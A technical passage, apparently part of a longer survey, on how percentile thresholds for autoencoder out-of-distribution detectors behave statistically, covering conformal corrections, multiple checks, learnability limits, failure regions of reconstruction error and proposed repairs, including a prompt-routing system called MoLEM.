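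For the $k$-th smallest to equal $u$, one number must fall at $u$, $k-1$ below it and $n-k$ above it. The density is therefore proportional to $u^{k-1}(1-u)^{n-k}$, which is a Beta distribution. The false-rejection rate $R = 1 - F(\delta)$ has the mirror image of this distribution:

$$R \sim \text{Beta}(n+1-k,\; k), \qquad \mu = \frac{n+1-k}{n+1}, \qquad \text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n+2}}$$

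*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses this result for outlier detectors in general. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) applies it to the threshold of an OOD detector in a control system and suggests using it to plan how much data to collect.

| Validation inputs | Rank used | Mean false-rejection rate | Standard deviation | Central 95% range |
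|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95th | 5.9% | 2.3% | 2.2% to 11.3% |
| 1,000 | 950th | 5.1% | 0.7% | 3.8% to 6.5% |

With 100 validation inputs, the true rate exceeds 5% about 62% of the time and exceeds 10% about 6% of the time. Making the validation set ten times larger cuts the standard deviation to a little under a third. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 examples for most purposes.

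Higher-percentile thresholds need more validation examples. The spread of $R$ relative to its mean is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the intended false-rejection rate, so a 99th-percentile threshold needs about five times as many examples as a 95th-percentile threshold for the same relative precision. Bates and colleagues note that even with 1,600 examples, a threshold meant to reject 1% could well reject more than 1.5%.

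### Are MoLEM's three rates different?

Random sampling affects MoLEM's false-rejection rates (2.0% for math, 3.6% for science and 8.4% for code) through both the 100 validation prompts used to set each threshold and the 500 test prompts Yu and colleagues drew to measure each rate. The number of rejected test prompts then follows a Beta-binomial distribution, a binomial whose success probability is itself random. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) includes a short proof.

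For 100 validation and 500 test prompts, this distribution has a mean of 5.9% and a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. If all three detectors work as intended, a given domain has a rate of 2.0% or less about one time in 28, 3.6% or less about one time in five, and 8.4% or more about one time in six. The math result of 2.0% is the least likely of these, but the chance that at least one of three domains comes out that low is about 10%. Sampling noise alone can therefore explain the figures, though they don't rule out real differences between the domains.

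More test prompts would hardly help settle this. With a known threshold, 500 test prompts would leave a standard deviation of only about one point, so most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 validation prompts. A remedy that needs little compute is to store all 600 errors for a domain, split them at random into 100 validation and 500 test errors many times, and average the results. The random splits would show how much of the gap between math and code came from which prompts happened to be in the validation set.

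### The conformal correction

The average of 5.9% is easy to bring below 5%. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that rank a new score among held-out ones, uses a slightly higher rank:

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

For $n = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, this gives the 96th smallest error instead of the 95th. Five gaps now lie above the threshold, so the average false-rejection rate is 5/101, or 4.95%. For $n = 1{,}000$, the rank changes from 950 to 951, which makes little difference.

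*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) compares thresholds with and without the correction. Without it, the average acceptance rate can miss its target by up to $1/(n+1)$ in either direction, while the corrected rate is never below the target and at most $1/(n+1)$ above it. The paper studies fast approximations to engineering simulations, but its argument uses only ranks, so it also applies to reconstruction errors. With fewer than 19 validation inputs, the formula gives a rank higher than $n$ at the 95% level, and only a threshold that accepts everything keeps the guarantee.

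Bates and colleagues express the same idea as a p-value. Their scores are low for unusual inputs, so for reconstruction errors the comparison has to be reversed:

$$p(h) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : e_i \ge e(h)\}}{n+1}$$

If three of 100 validation errors are larger than a new prompt's error, the prompt's p-value is 4/101, or 0.040, and a detector at the 5% level flags it. If five are larger, the p-value is 0.059 and the prompt passes. Flagging every prompt with a p-value of at most 0.05 flags the same prompts as the corrected threshold.

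The p-value measures how rare such a large error is among familiar inputs. It isn't the probability that the prompt is familiar, which also depends on how common OOD prompts are and how large their errors tend to be. P-values from different autoencoders share a scale, so a system like MoLEM could choose the domain with the largest p-value. Picking the domain before or after testing against the threshold would then give the same result, as it would if the system divided each error by its own threshold.

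### An average guarantee and a guarantee for one validation set

The correction fixes the average rejection rate across validation sets, but a designer uses one threshold for every later prompt. If that threshold is too low, it will keep rejecting too many familiar inputs. With 100 validation inputs, the corrected threshold still has a 44% chance of rejecting more than 5% of familiar inputs. Bates and colleagues describe the guarantee as one that holds on average for researchers with different datasets but may not satisfy any one of them.

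A stronger guarantee limits the chance of drawing a bad validation set. The designer picks a tolerated risk, say 10%, and uses the Beta distribution to find the lowest rank for which $R$ exceeds 5% with at most that probability. The threshold is then the 99th smallest error among 100 validation inputs, or about the 960th among 1,000. The average false-rejection rates are 2.0% and 4.1%, so the smaller validation set requires a much looser threshold, which OOD inputs can pass more easily. Meeting this standard takes at least 45 validation inputs.

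This calculation works for one cutoff that the designer fixes in advance. If the cutoff may change later, the guarantee must hold for all cutoffs at once, and Bates and colleagues construct adjusted p-values that provide such a guarantee. In one of their examples, with 1,000 validation points and a 10% risk, an ordinary p-value of about 0.025 becomes 0.038. These larger p-values make real outliers harder to flag.

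*Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) applies the same caution to benchmark scores. It replaces the measured share of falsely flagged familiar inputs with a deliberately pessimistic estimate and recomputes AUROC and the false-positive rate from it. The corrected figures are less likely to overstate the detector's performance, though they aren't necessarily more accurate. This seems a sensible precaution for small test sets.

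### When the validation data are not what they seem

The Beta result assumes that the validation inputs are independent and come from the same source as the familiar inputs the detector receives in use. Changing traffic breaks this assumption, and duplicates can too. A hundred math prompts generated from twenty templates provide less information than a hundred written separately, so the true rate can vary more than the formula implies.

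OOD inputs in the validation set usually raise the threshold. Suppose five of 100 validation prompts are mislabelled and have larger errors than the other 95. The threshold, set at the 95th smallest error, is then the largest error among the familiar prompts. The average false-rejection rate drops to 1/96, or about 1%, but more OOD inputs also pass. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that contamination usually has this effect in real data, and proves that the effect follows when outliers tend to have more extreme scores. If the autoencoder reconstructs the OOD inputs unusually well, they lower the threshold instead, and false rejections rise.

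If the training set contains enough unlabelled attacks, an autoencoder can learn to reconstruct them as if they were normal traffic, as Rasyidi, Alhussein and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Autoencoders for Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection*. A clean validation set would still give the intended false-rejection rate, so the designer would not notice the problem.

Even with perfect data, the 5% is an overall rate and may not hold for every kind of prompt. Suppose 5% of familiar math problems contain a table, and these problems have the largest errors. A 95th-percentile threshold can reject almost all of them and nothing else while still meeting its target. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction* recommends a separate threshold for each group when this matters. Each group then needs its own validation set, and if that set is small, the rejection rate can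 again vary widely, as it did with 100 prompts.

### Why training errors give too low a threshold

The argument about gaps requires that swapping the new input with any of the scored inputs would not affect the result. Training inputs fail this requirement because the autoencoder has adjusted its weights to reconstruct them. The more it overfits by learning peculiarities of individual training examples, the further the threshold falls below the intended percentile.

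Moderate overfitting can raise the false-alarm rate far above the intended 5%. Suppose that errors on new familiar inputs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and that errors on training inputs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.5. The 95th percentile of the training errors is about 1.5, and 22% of new familiar inputs exceed it. Scoring 100,000 training inputs instead of 1,000 would not help unless it also reduced the overfitting, because it would only estimate the wrong percentile more precisely.

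This can easily happen with the Python library DataEval. Its autoencoder detector, which works on images, has a single fitting function that takes one reference dataset, trains the network on it and infers the threshold. The user specifies what percentage of the reference data to treat as normal (95% by default). The function's documentation doesn't mention a separate validation set. The documentation for an older version, *OOD_AE*, gives a default of 100%, which would put the threshold at the largest error in the reference data.

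How much this matters depends on the network and the data. A small autoencoder trained on many examples may have almost the same errors on training and held-out inputs. Users can check by passing held-out images to the library's scoring function and computing a percentile from the raw errors it returns. A milder version of the problem arises when designers use the same validation inputs to choose the bottleneck width or decide when to stop training, because they then favour networks that happen to suit those inputs.

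Reusing data can also mislead after the threshold is set. Tran, Nguyen and Vo (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection after Representation Learning-based Domain Adaptation*, consider systems that flag the 5% of a batch with the largest reconstruction errors. Such a system flags 5% of every batch, even one with no anomalies. A standard test of whether each flagged record really differs from the others can't reliably catch these mistakes, because it doesn't account for the records having been selected for looking unusual. In an example with patient records, the standard test had a false-positive rate of 45% over 120 repetitions and 70% over 240, instead of the intended 5%. A test that accounted for the selection had rates of 5.0% and 5.2%.

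### Percentiles compared with standard deviations

Some designers set the threshold at the mean error plus a fixed number of standard deviations, as Taetz and colleagues did for human movements. The false-rejection rate of such a threshold depends on the shape of the error distribution. The table gives the rates for a bell curve, an exponential distribution (which has a long right tail) and the worst possible shape, calculated as if the designer knew the mean, standard deviation and percentile exactly.

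| Threshold | Bell curve | Exponential | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean + 1.645 SD | 5.0% | 7.1% | 27% |
| Mean + 2 SD | 2.3% | 5.0% | 20% |
| Mean + 3 SD | 0.13% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 95th percentile | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Reconstruction errors are often skewed to the right because they can't fall below zero, while a few odd but familiar prompts can have very large errors. A single extreme value can also move the two-standard-deviation threshold much more than the percentile threshold. Suppose that 100 validation errors have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so the two-standard-deviation threshold is 1.4. If one typical error changes to 21, the mean rises to 1.2 and the standard deviation to about 2.0, which raises that threshold to about 5.2. The 95th-percentile threshold, which is the 95th smallest error, rises at most to the value that was previously 96th smallest.

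The standard-deviation rule has two advantages when the errors follow a bell curve. Its false-rejection rate varies less, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points for 100 validation inputs and a 5% target, compared with 2.3 for the percentile. It can also set a threshold beyond the largest validation error, which a percentile can't do, so 100 inputs are far too few to set a 99.9% threshold by counting. Plotting the validation errors would show whether a bell curve is plausible in the middle, but 100 points provide little information about the far tail, where the threshold lies.

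A third rule sets the threshold at the largest held-out error. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) uses this rule for a detector that predicts an agent's next state, but not for its autoencoder. With $n$ held-out examples, the rule's average false-rejection rate is $1/(n+1)$, which is about 1% for 100 examples and 0.01% for 10,000. Collecting more held-out examples therefore makes the detector more permissive, because a larger sample usually has a larger maximum error.

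### Many checks and many detectors

A 5% false-rejection rate applies to one check. If a system checks twenty familiar prompts independently, the chance of at least one false rejection is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The chance of at least one false rejection in twenty checks matters if a single rejection has lasting effects, such as switching off an add-on for the rest of a conversation. Messages in the same conversation tend to resemble each other, so false rejections probably cluster, which would make the chance somewhat lower than 64%. Uncertainty about the threshold has a larger effect. With 100 validation inputs, the true false rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.2% to 11.3%, which puts the chance for twenty independent checks between about 36% and 91%.

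The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of checks. Each check then has a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, which keeps the total chance just below 5%. But the conformal formula requires at least 399 validation inputs to set a threshold this strict, and the higher threshold lets more OOD inputs through. Another approach is to raise an alarm only when large errors persist, as Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues (2026) do for simulated aircraft engines in *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders*. This works better for an engine that fails slowly than for a single unfamiliar prompt.

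If the system can process prompts in batches, it can control the expected share of its flags that are mistakes. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of $m$ prompts, finds the largest $j$ for which the $j$-th smallest is at most $j\alpha/m$, and flags the $j$ prompts with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the expected share of familiar prompts among the flagged ones at or below $\alpha$, averaged over validation sets. With a small validation set, however, the procedure may flag nothing, because the p-values cannot be small enough. With 100 validation inputs, for example, no p-value can be smaller than 1/101, so in a batch of 500 prompts with $\alpha = 0.1$, the procedure flags either no prompts or at least 50.

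Other ways of combining p-values fail because all the prompts share one validation set. If the errors in that set happen to be low, every new prompt looks slightly more unusual than it should. Fisher's combination test, which checks whether a whole batch is familiar by adding up the logarithms of the p-values, requires those p-values to be independent. Bates and colleagues show that when the batch is three times the size of a large validation set, a Fisher test designed to reject 5% of familiar batches rejects 20.5%.

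Several detectors working side by side create the opposite problem if the system accepts an input whenever any of them does. Let $\beta_s$ be the false-acceptance rate of autoencoder $s$ on some kind of OOD input. If the autoencoders make their mistakes independently, the rate for the whole system is

$$\beta_{\text{any}} = 1 - \prod_s (1 - \beta_s)$$

If each autoencoder independently accepts 2% of these inputs, at least one of three will accept 5.9% of them, and at least one of twenty will accept 33%. Without independence, the combined rate lies between the largest single rate and the sum of all the rates. A system that adds a domain every few months therefore becomes more permissive, even if every new threshold is set correctly.

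### Why the percentile cannot limit false acceptance

Let $G(x)$ be the share of OOD inputs with a reconstruction error of at most $x$. The two error rates are then

$$\text{false rejection} = 1 - F(\delta), \qquad \text{false acceptance} = G(\delta)$$

The validation errors can be used to estimate $F$ but not $G$, so the false-acceptance rate can be anything from 0 to 100%. If the autoencoder reconstructs OOD inputs exactly as well as familiar ones, so that $G = F$, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs also accepts 95% of OOD inputs. More validation data, the conformal correction and the stronger guarantee of Bates and colleagues do not change this.

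A designer can estimate $G(\delta)$ from a sample of OOD inputs, but the estimate applies only to inputs from the same source. With Yu and colleagues' code prompts, for example, the designer can estimate how often a math detector accepts code, but not how often it accepts legal questions.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, prove that under several sets of assumptions no method can learn to recognise all OOD inputs from familiar data alone. Their standard is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which an algorithm receives familiar examples and chooses a rule from a fixed set. As the number of examples grows, the chosen rule's expected performance must approach that of the best rule in the set for every combination of familiar and OOD distributions under consideration.

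*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the work, first allows every possible combination of familiar and OOD sources. Detection is then not learnable for any set containing rules that disagree about which inputs to flag. The difficulty arises when the same input can come from either source. The best decision then depends on how often it comes from each, and familiar examples contain no information about the OOD source.

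Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result that holds even when the OOD distributions never overlap with the familiar one. It assumes that every input is flagged by at least one rule, that the number of inputs a rule can accept has no upper limit, and that the set of rules has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. It is generally finite for the neural networks in common use, and in ordinary supervised learning a finite value normally makes learning possible.

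Similar results hold for AUROC, so the problem doesn't come only from choosing a cutoff. It remains even though computers store hidden states with limited precision, which makes the number of possible vectors finite. For AUROC, Fang and colleagues require only that the number of possible inputs be large compared with the VC dimension of the comparisons the detector can make, and the number of possible hidden states is enormous.

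These theorems concern worst cases, so a method can still work well on many OOD sources. An autoencoder trained on math prompts may, for example, reject questions about law. Fang and colleagues also show that when only a finite number of familiar distributions are possible and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a "compatibility" condition holds. For each familiar distribution, there must be a single rule that is almost as good as possible both on familiar inputs and on every OOD distribution that might accompany them.

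Suppose a detector has a fixed reconstruction error function and an adjustable cutoff, and the errors of familiar inputs are spread between 0 and 1. If the errors of every possible OOD source lie above 1, a cutoff of 1 separates familiar inputs from all of them, and a designer with enough validation data can find it. But if one possible source has errors spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, a cutoff of 1 accepts half of its inputs, while a cutoff of 0.5 rejects them all but also rejects many familiar inputs. More validation data would locate the upper end of the familiar errors more precisely, but would not show whether such a source exists.

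## The mathematics of the score: why a low error need not mean a familiar input

The simplest kind of autoencoder is linear, meaning that its encoder and decoder only multiply by fixed weights and add constants. For a linear autoencoder, OOD inputs with small errors always exist, and anyone who knows the weights can construct them. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) extend a 1988 argument by Bourlard and Kamp to prove that a linear autoencoder can copy inputs perfectly at any distance from its training data.

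### A flat surface has no edge

Let $m$ be the mean of the familiar vectors and $k$ the width of the bottleneck. A linear autoencoder with the lowest possible average error computes

$$\hat h = m + VV^\top (h - m)$$

The $k$ columns of $V$ are the directions in which the familiar vectors vary most. They have length one and are at right angles to each other, so $V^\top V = I$. Now take any list $c$ of $k$ numbers and form the vector $a = m + Vc$. Its copy is

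$$\hat a = m + VV^\top Vc = m + Vc = a$$

so its error is exactly zero. The argument puts no limit on the size of $c$. If $c$ points away from the codes of the familiar inputs, making it longer moves $a$ as far as one likes from every familiar vector, and the error stays at zero.

The reason is that the squared distance from the mean splits into a part along the surface that the autoencoder can copy and a part at right angles to it:

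$$\lVert h - m \rVert^2 = \lVert V^\top (h - m) \rVert^2 + e(h)$$

The error therefore carries no information about how far along the surface an input lies.

Suppose the familiar points lie on the line $y = x$ between (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the threshold is 0.1. The point (100, 100) is about 139 units from the nearest familiar point, but it lies on the same line, so its error is 0 and the detector accepts it. The point (1.5, 1.0) is only 0.35 units from the nearest familiar point. Its reconstruction is (1.25, 1.25), so its error is 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125 and the detector flags it. Changing the threshold can't help, because the detector accepts (100, 100) even at a threshold of zero.

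How much this matters depends on which OOD inputs the detector receives. Random noise is easy to catch. If a linear autoencoder had MoLEM's dimensions, with 128 bottleneck units for 2,560 entries, a change in a random direction would on average have 5% of its squared length along the surface, and the other 95% would count as error. The detector is more likely to miss inputs that differ from familiar ones in the same ways that familiar inputs differ from each other, but to a greater degree. If it was trained on math problems, such an input might be a problem much longer than any in the training set.

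### What changes when the network is nonlinear

Working systems use nonlinear autoencoders. Yu and colleagues use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and output zero for negative ones. As long as no unit switches on or off, a ReLU network is a linear function of its input. As an input moves away from the data in a fixed direction, the units eventually stop switching, and the network stays linear from then on. If the reconstruction is accurate at the edge of the data, it can therefore stay accurate well beyond it.

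An autoencoder for the points on $y = x$ can use a single ReLU unit that adds the two entries and a decoder that outputs half the sum twice. It still copies (100, 100) perfectly, but at (−100, −100) the ReLU outputs 0, so the copy is (0, 0) and the error is 20,000. The nonlinearity therefore raises the error for points on the negative half of the line, while points arbitrarily far along the positive half still have zero error.

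Bouman and Heskes looked for the same behaviour in trained networks. They generated small two-dimensional datasets, with 100 points in a single cluster, 100 in each of two clusters, or 100 along a curved band, and trained autoencoders with a one-unit bottleneck on them. With ReLU units and one cluster, the network reconstructed points well outside the data almost perfectly, and better than many points within the data's own area. The curved band produced even larger areas of low error outside the data, including with a deeper network. With two clusters, the error was also low in an area between them.

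Networks with sigmoid units, whose output levels off for very large and very small inputs, did better. When they were trained on one cluster, the area of low error ended roughly where the data did. When they were trained on two clusters, a band of low error still appeared between them. Sigmoid networks are harder to train when they have many layers, which is why most designers use ReLU.

Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder with a two-unit bottleneck on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded a grid of possible codes into images, ran each image through the autoencoder again and looked for low errors away from the codes of the training digits. One such image shared some strokes with the training digits but resembled none of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training digit was 8.47. These errors must be sums over pixels, since an average couldn't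 exceed 1. With an autoencoder trained on 0 and 1, a blend of the two digits had an error of 0.022, while real ones had errors of at least 1.61.

These comparisons prove that the failures exist, but they exaggerate their size. The decoder can necessarily reproduce an image that it generated, whereas real handwriting has details that can't be encoded in two numbers. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the autoencoder trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7 and tested it on the other seven. Its AUROC was 0.866, so in most pairs of real images with one trained and one untrained digit, the untrained digit had the higher error.

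A designer can't easily tell whether a particular autoencoder has such a region. In the image experiments, the regions depended on the random starting weights and the choice of digits, and some disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for them before use. A grid search is enough with two bottleneck units, but with 128 units, testing ten values per unit would require $10^{128}$ points. Bouman and Heskes suggest following the gradient of the error instead, which can find bad regions but can't show that there are none.

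### Beyond the data, between clusters, and copying everything

An autoencoder can extrapolate, continuing a pattern past the end of the data as at (100, 100), but it can also interpolate, filling the gaps between groups of familiar inputs. Suppose that every familiar vector has the form $(t, 0, 0)$ or $(0, t, 0)$, where $t$ may be positive or negative. A linear autoencoder that copies both groups exactly must also copy the sum of any two vectors from them, so it reconstructs $(3, 3, 0)$ with zero error, although this vector belongs to neither group.

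Yamaç and colleagues call this join blindness, after "join", the mathematical term for the smallest flat surface that contains all the groups. A nonlinear network could in principle learn just the two lines, but nothing in the training objective excludes the rest of the plane. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) describes the same gap and argues that the error should rise wherever familiar data become rarer.

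A bottleneck that is too narrow causes the opposite failure, a high error on a familiar input. With one unit, a linear autoencoder can keep only one of the two lines. If it keeps the first axis, the familiar vector (0, 3, 0) has an error of 9 and the detector rejects it. When groups share some directions, a narrow network may keep only those and lose whatever distinguishes each group, a tendency Yamaç and colleagues call meet preference. In their digit experiment, widening the bottleneck from two units to nine raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893, so two units were evidently too few.

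An autoencoder trained on math and code prompts together might therefore accept unfamiliar mixtures of the two. Training one autoencoder per domain, as in MoLEM, should reduce this risk but can't remove it, because a single domain also contains groups. Within math, for example, inputs that fall between algebra and geometry problems could also have a low error. Nobody appears to have tested either case on prompts.

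An autoencoder with too wide a bottleneck fails in a different way, by copying every input. In *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) produced this failure by giving an autoencoder for two-dimensional points a three-unit bottleneck. The network became almost an identity function, and its error was of little use for identifying outliers. Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024) showed that Kermiche's remedy, a sufficiently narrow bottleneck, prevents such copying.

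Preventing an autoencoder from learning the identity function does not stop it from extrapolating and interpolating. Bouman and Heskes used a two-unit bottleneck to rule out the identity function and still found both. An autoencoder that Yoon and colleagues trained on handwritten digits failed to copy a picture of a shirt, so it had not learned the identity function either, but it accurately copied a black square and characters from other alphabets. Checking that an autoencoder copies some unfamiliar inputs badly is therefore a weak test of whether it will copy others badly.

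### Two conditions for a meaningful error

Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gives two conditions for a low error to indicate a familiar input. The input's code must lie where the codes of familiar inputs lie, and the decoder must be able to turn such codes back into familiar inputs. If both hold, the decoder turns an OOD input's code into something familiar, which differs from the input, so the error is above zero. The error can still be small if the difference is small.

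The point (100, 100) violates the condition on codes because its code is far outside the familiar range. A bottleneck that is too narrow violates the condition on the decoder. The two conditions conflict in practice, because squeezing the codes into a small region makes unusual ones easier to notice but gives the decoder less information. Interpolation can cause problems for Zhou's scheme because the midpoint between two clusters of codes violates the condition on codes, but a designer who checks only the overall range won't notice.

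Zhou also shows why inputs with small entries tend to have small errors. Within one linear piece of a ReLU network, the copy of $h$ is $\Gamma h + B$ for some matrix $\Gamma$ and vector $B$. It follows that

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert \le \lVert I - \Gamma \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert + \lVert B \rVert$$

For a vector close to zero, the error can exceed $\lVert B \rVert$ only slightly. An autoencoder without added constants copies a vector of zeros perfectly, whatever its training data. The inequality gives only an upper limit, so a long vector may have a large error but need not, as (100, 100) shows.

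This matters because image classifiers often produce smaller internal values for unfamiliar images. Zhou tested this with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, as the familiar data. Zhou started with an autoencoder that copied pixels and had an extra module to keep its codes compact. The next version replaced the pixels with classifier features, and the last also divided the error by the length of the feature vector. The table gives the AUROC for five sets of unfamiliar images.

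| Unfamiliar images | Pixels, plain error | Features, plain error | Features, error divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 0.892 | 0.367 | 0.986 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 0.894 | 0.801 | 0.952 |
| LSUN, cropped | 0.700 | 0.075 | 0.981 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.933 | 0.805 | 0.957 |
| iSUN | 0.894 | 0.823 | 0.948 |

Using plain reconstruction error on features, the detector ranked cropped LSUN images as more familiar than the familiar images in over 92% of pairs. Dividing the error by the length of the feature vector fixed this with almost no downside. Suppose a familiar vector has length 10 and its reconstruction is 1 unit away, while an unfamiliar vector has length 2 and its reconstruction is 0.8 units away. The familiar vector has the larger plain error, but after dividing by length, its error is 0.1 and the unfamiliar vector's is 0.4.

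Simple inputs can cause a similar reversal. Yamaç and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder (an autoencoder with a probability model of its codes) on sharp photographs. Heavy blurring cut its average squared error to about a ninth, because a blurred image has less detail to copy. It is an open question whether short or repetitive prompts produce hidden states that are similarly easy to copy. Mittag and colleagues rightly warn against treating the error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal.

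### Repairs and what they cost

The cheapest repair checks the code as well as the copy. Denouden and colleagues did this in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*. They computed the Mahalanobis distance between an input's code $z$ and the mean $\mu$ of the training codes, which scales the distance by how much the codes vary in each direction:

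$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training codes. The new score is the sum of this distance and the reconstruction error, each divided by its standard deviation on validation data. If the familiar points are spread evenly along $y = x$ between (1, 1) and (2, 2), the code of (100, 100) lies about 341 standard deviations from the mean, so the detector flags it.

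Denouden and colleagues tried the combined score on their single-digit autoencoders, with the other digits as OOD images. The combined score raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.912 for the digit 3 with a bottleneck of eight units, and from 0.827 to 0.938 for the digit 2 with 16 units. But it lowered the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.802 for the digit 5 with two units. Very wide bottlenecks also gave poor results. With 512 units, the AUROC for the digit 2 was 0.691 without the distance and 0.662 with it.

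This repair adds little computation. Its main weakness is that it uses a single mean and covariance to describe all familiar codes, as if they formed one cluster. If they form two clusters around −5 and 5, a code of 0 is at the mean and has a distance of zero, even though it is far from both clusters. The repair therefore handles codes outside the familiar range but can miss unfamiliar codes between clusters. It also needs its own percentile threshold, since the old one applied only to the reconstruction error.

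Yoon and colleagues change the training instead. Their normalized autoencoder treats the error as the basis of a probability density:

$$p(h) = \frac{1}{\Omega} \exp\!\left(-\frac{e(h)}{T}\right)$$

The constant $\Omega$ makes the total probability equal 1, and $T$ sets how quickly the density falls as the error grows. Because the total is fixed, assigning high density to unfamiliar regions leaves less probability for familiar data. Each training step lowers the error on familiar inputs and raises it on artificial inputs sampled from the model's own density. If the network reconstructs inputs in an unfamiliar region well, sampling should eventually produce points there, and training then raises their error.

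| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, ordinary autoencoder | AUROC, normalized autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine handwritten digits | The tenth digit (average) | 0.677 | 0.955 |
| All digits except 1 | The digit 1 | 0.131 | 0.919 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.175 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Plain grey squares | 0.006 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Random noise | 1.0 | 1.0 |

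The ordinary autoencoder detects noise perfectly but almost always gets grey squares wrong, so a test on noise alone would have been misleading. Normalization brings large gains, but they depend on how the artificial inputs are drawn. With two standard sampling methods, the average for the left-out digits was 0.679 and 0.682, hardly better than the ordinary autoencoder. The successful method starts its search from outputs of the decoder. It has to run at every training step, and on real images it worked well only after ordinary pre-training. Yoon and colleagues also chose the settings using a separate set of unfamiliar images, which a designer with only familiar prompts would not have. After training, scoring an input takes no more computation than before.

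A less expensive approach trains on slightly damaged copies of familiar inputs. For a familiar vector $h$ and a damaged version $h'$, with $D$ now standing for any suitable distance, Yamaç and colleagues add the loss

$$D(\hat h', h) + \max\bigl(0,\; \alpha D(h', h) - D(\hat h', h')\bigr)$$

The left-hand term pulls the copy of the damaged input towards the clean original. The right-hand term pushes the copy away from the damaged input until the gap reaches a margin, which $\alpha$ sets in proportion to the damage. On photographs with blur, noise, rain or underwater haze, this raised the average AUROC from 0.504 to 0.929. Training included no rain or underwater images, so the method generalised beyond the types of damage used in training. But the mathematical guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods that the damaged inputs sample, and it is far from obvious how to damage a hidden state appropriately.

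Another family of repairs compares features at several layers. Zhou's detector compresses a feature vector in two steps and trains a separate decoder to undo each one. It then multiplies a score for how typical the final code is by a score for each of the two errors. Compared with a single decoder, this raised the AUROC on resized TinyImageNet images from 0.964 to 0.984. But the method needs a classifier trained on labelled data, and prompts for a general language model have no such labels. Zhou also had to switch off weight decay, a standard technique against overfitting, and the accuracy of one of the two networks on CIFAR-100 then fell from 77% to 72%.

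Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train the detector without labels. They take features from several layers of an image network, standardise each layer's features, add random noise and train a network to remove it. The score compares the direction of the original and restored features at each layer, so their length doesn't affect the score. The idea would carry over naturally to the layers of a language model, but the denoising network has 16 blocks and can run several times per input, which takes much more computation than one pass through a small autoencoder.

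### A few very large entries

All of these results come from images, small tables or recordings of other kinds. Squared error has a particular problem with hidden states because a few entries can be far larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that these entries can be thousands of times larger. At one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry was about 2,600, while the median size was 0.2.

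If an autoencoder misses an entry of 2,600 by 1%, that adds 26² = 676 to the reconstruction error. An error of 0.2 in every one of the roughly 4,100 other entries adds only about 164. A detector trained on such vectors would therefore mostly measure how well it copies one or two entries. It would also use its bottleneck for them first, since that lowers the average error most. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry had a standard deviation of 141 across texts, so the decoder could not just store it as a constant.

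The position of these entries matters when choosing a summary vector. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, mainly in the middle layers. The last token of a one-sentence prompt that ends in its only full stop would therefore have them, but the last token of a two-sentence prompt would not, so two equally familiar prompts could have very different errors. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the massive values to a single entry in the input to one layer's feed-forward network. The values appear once that entry passes a certain level.

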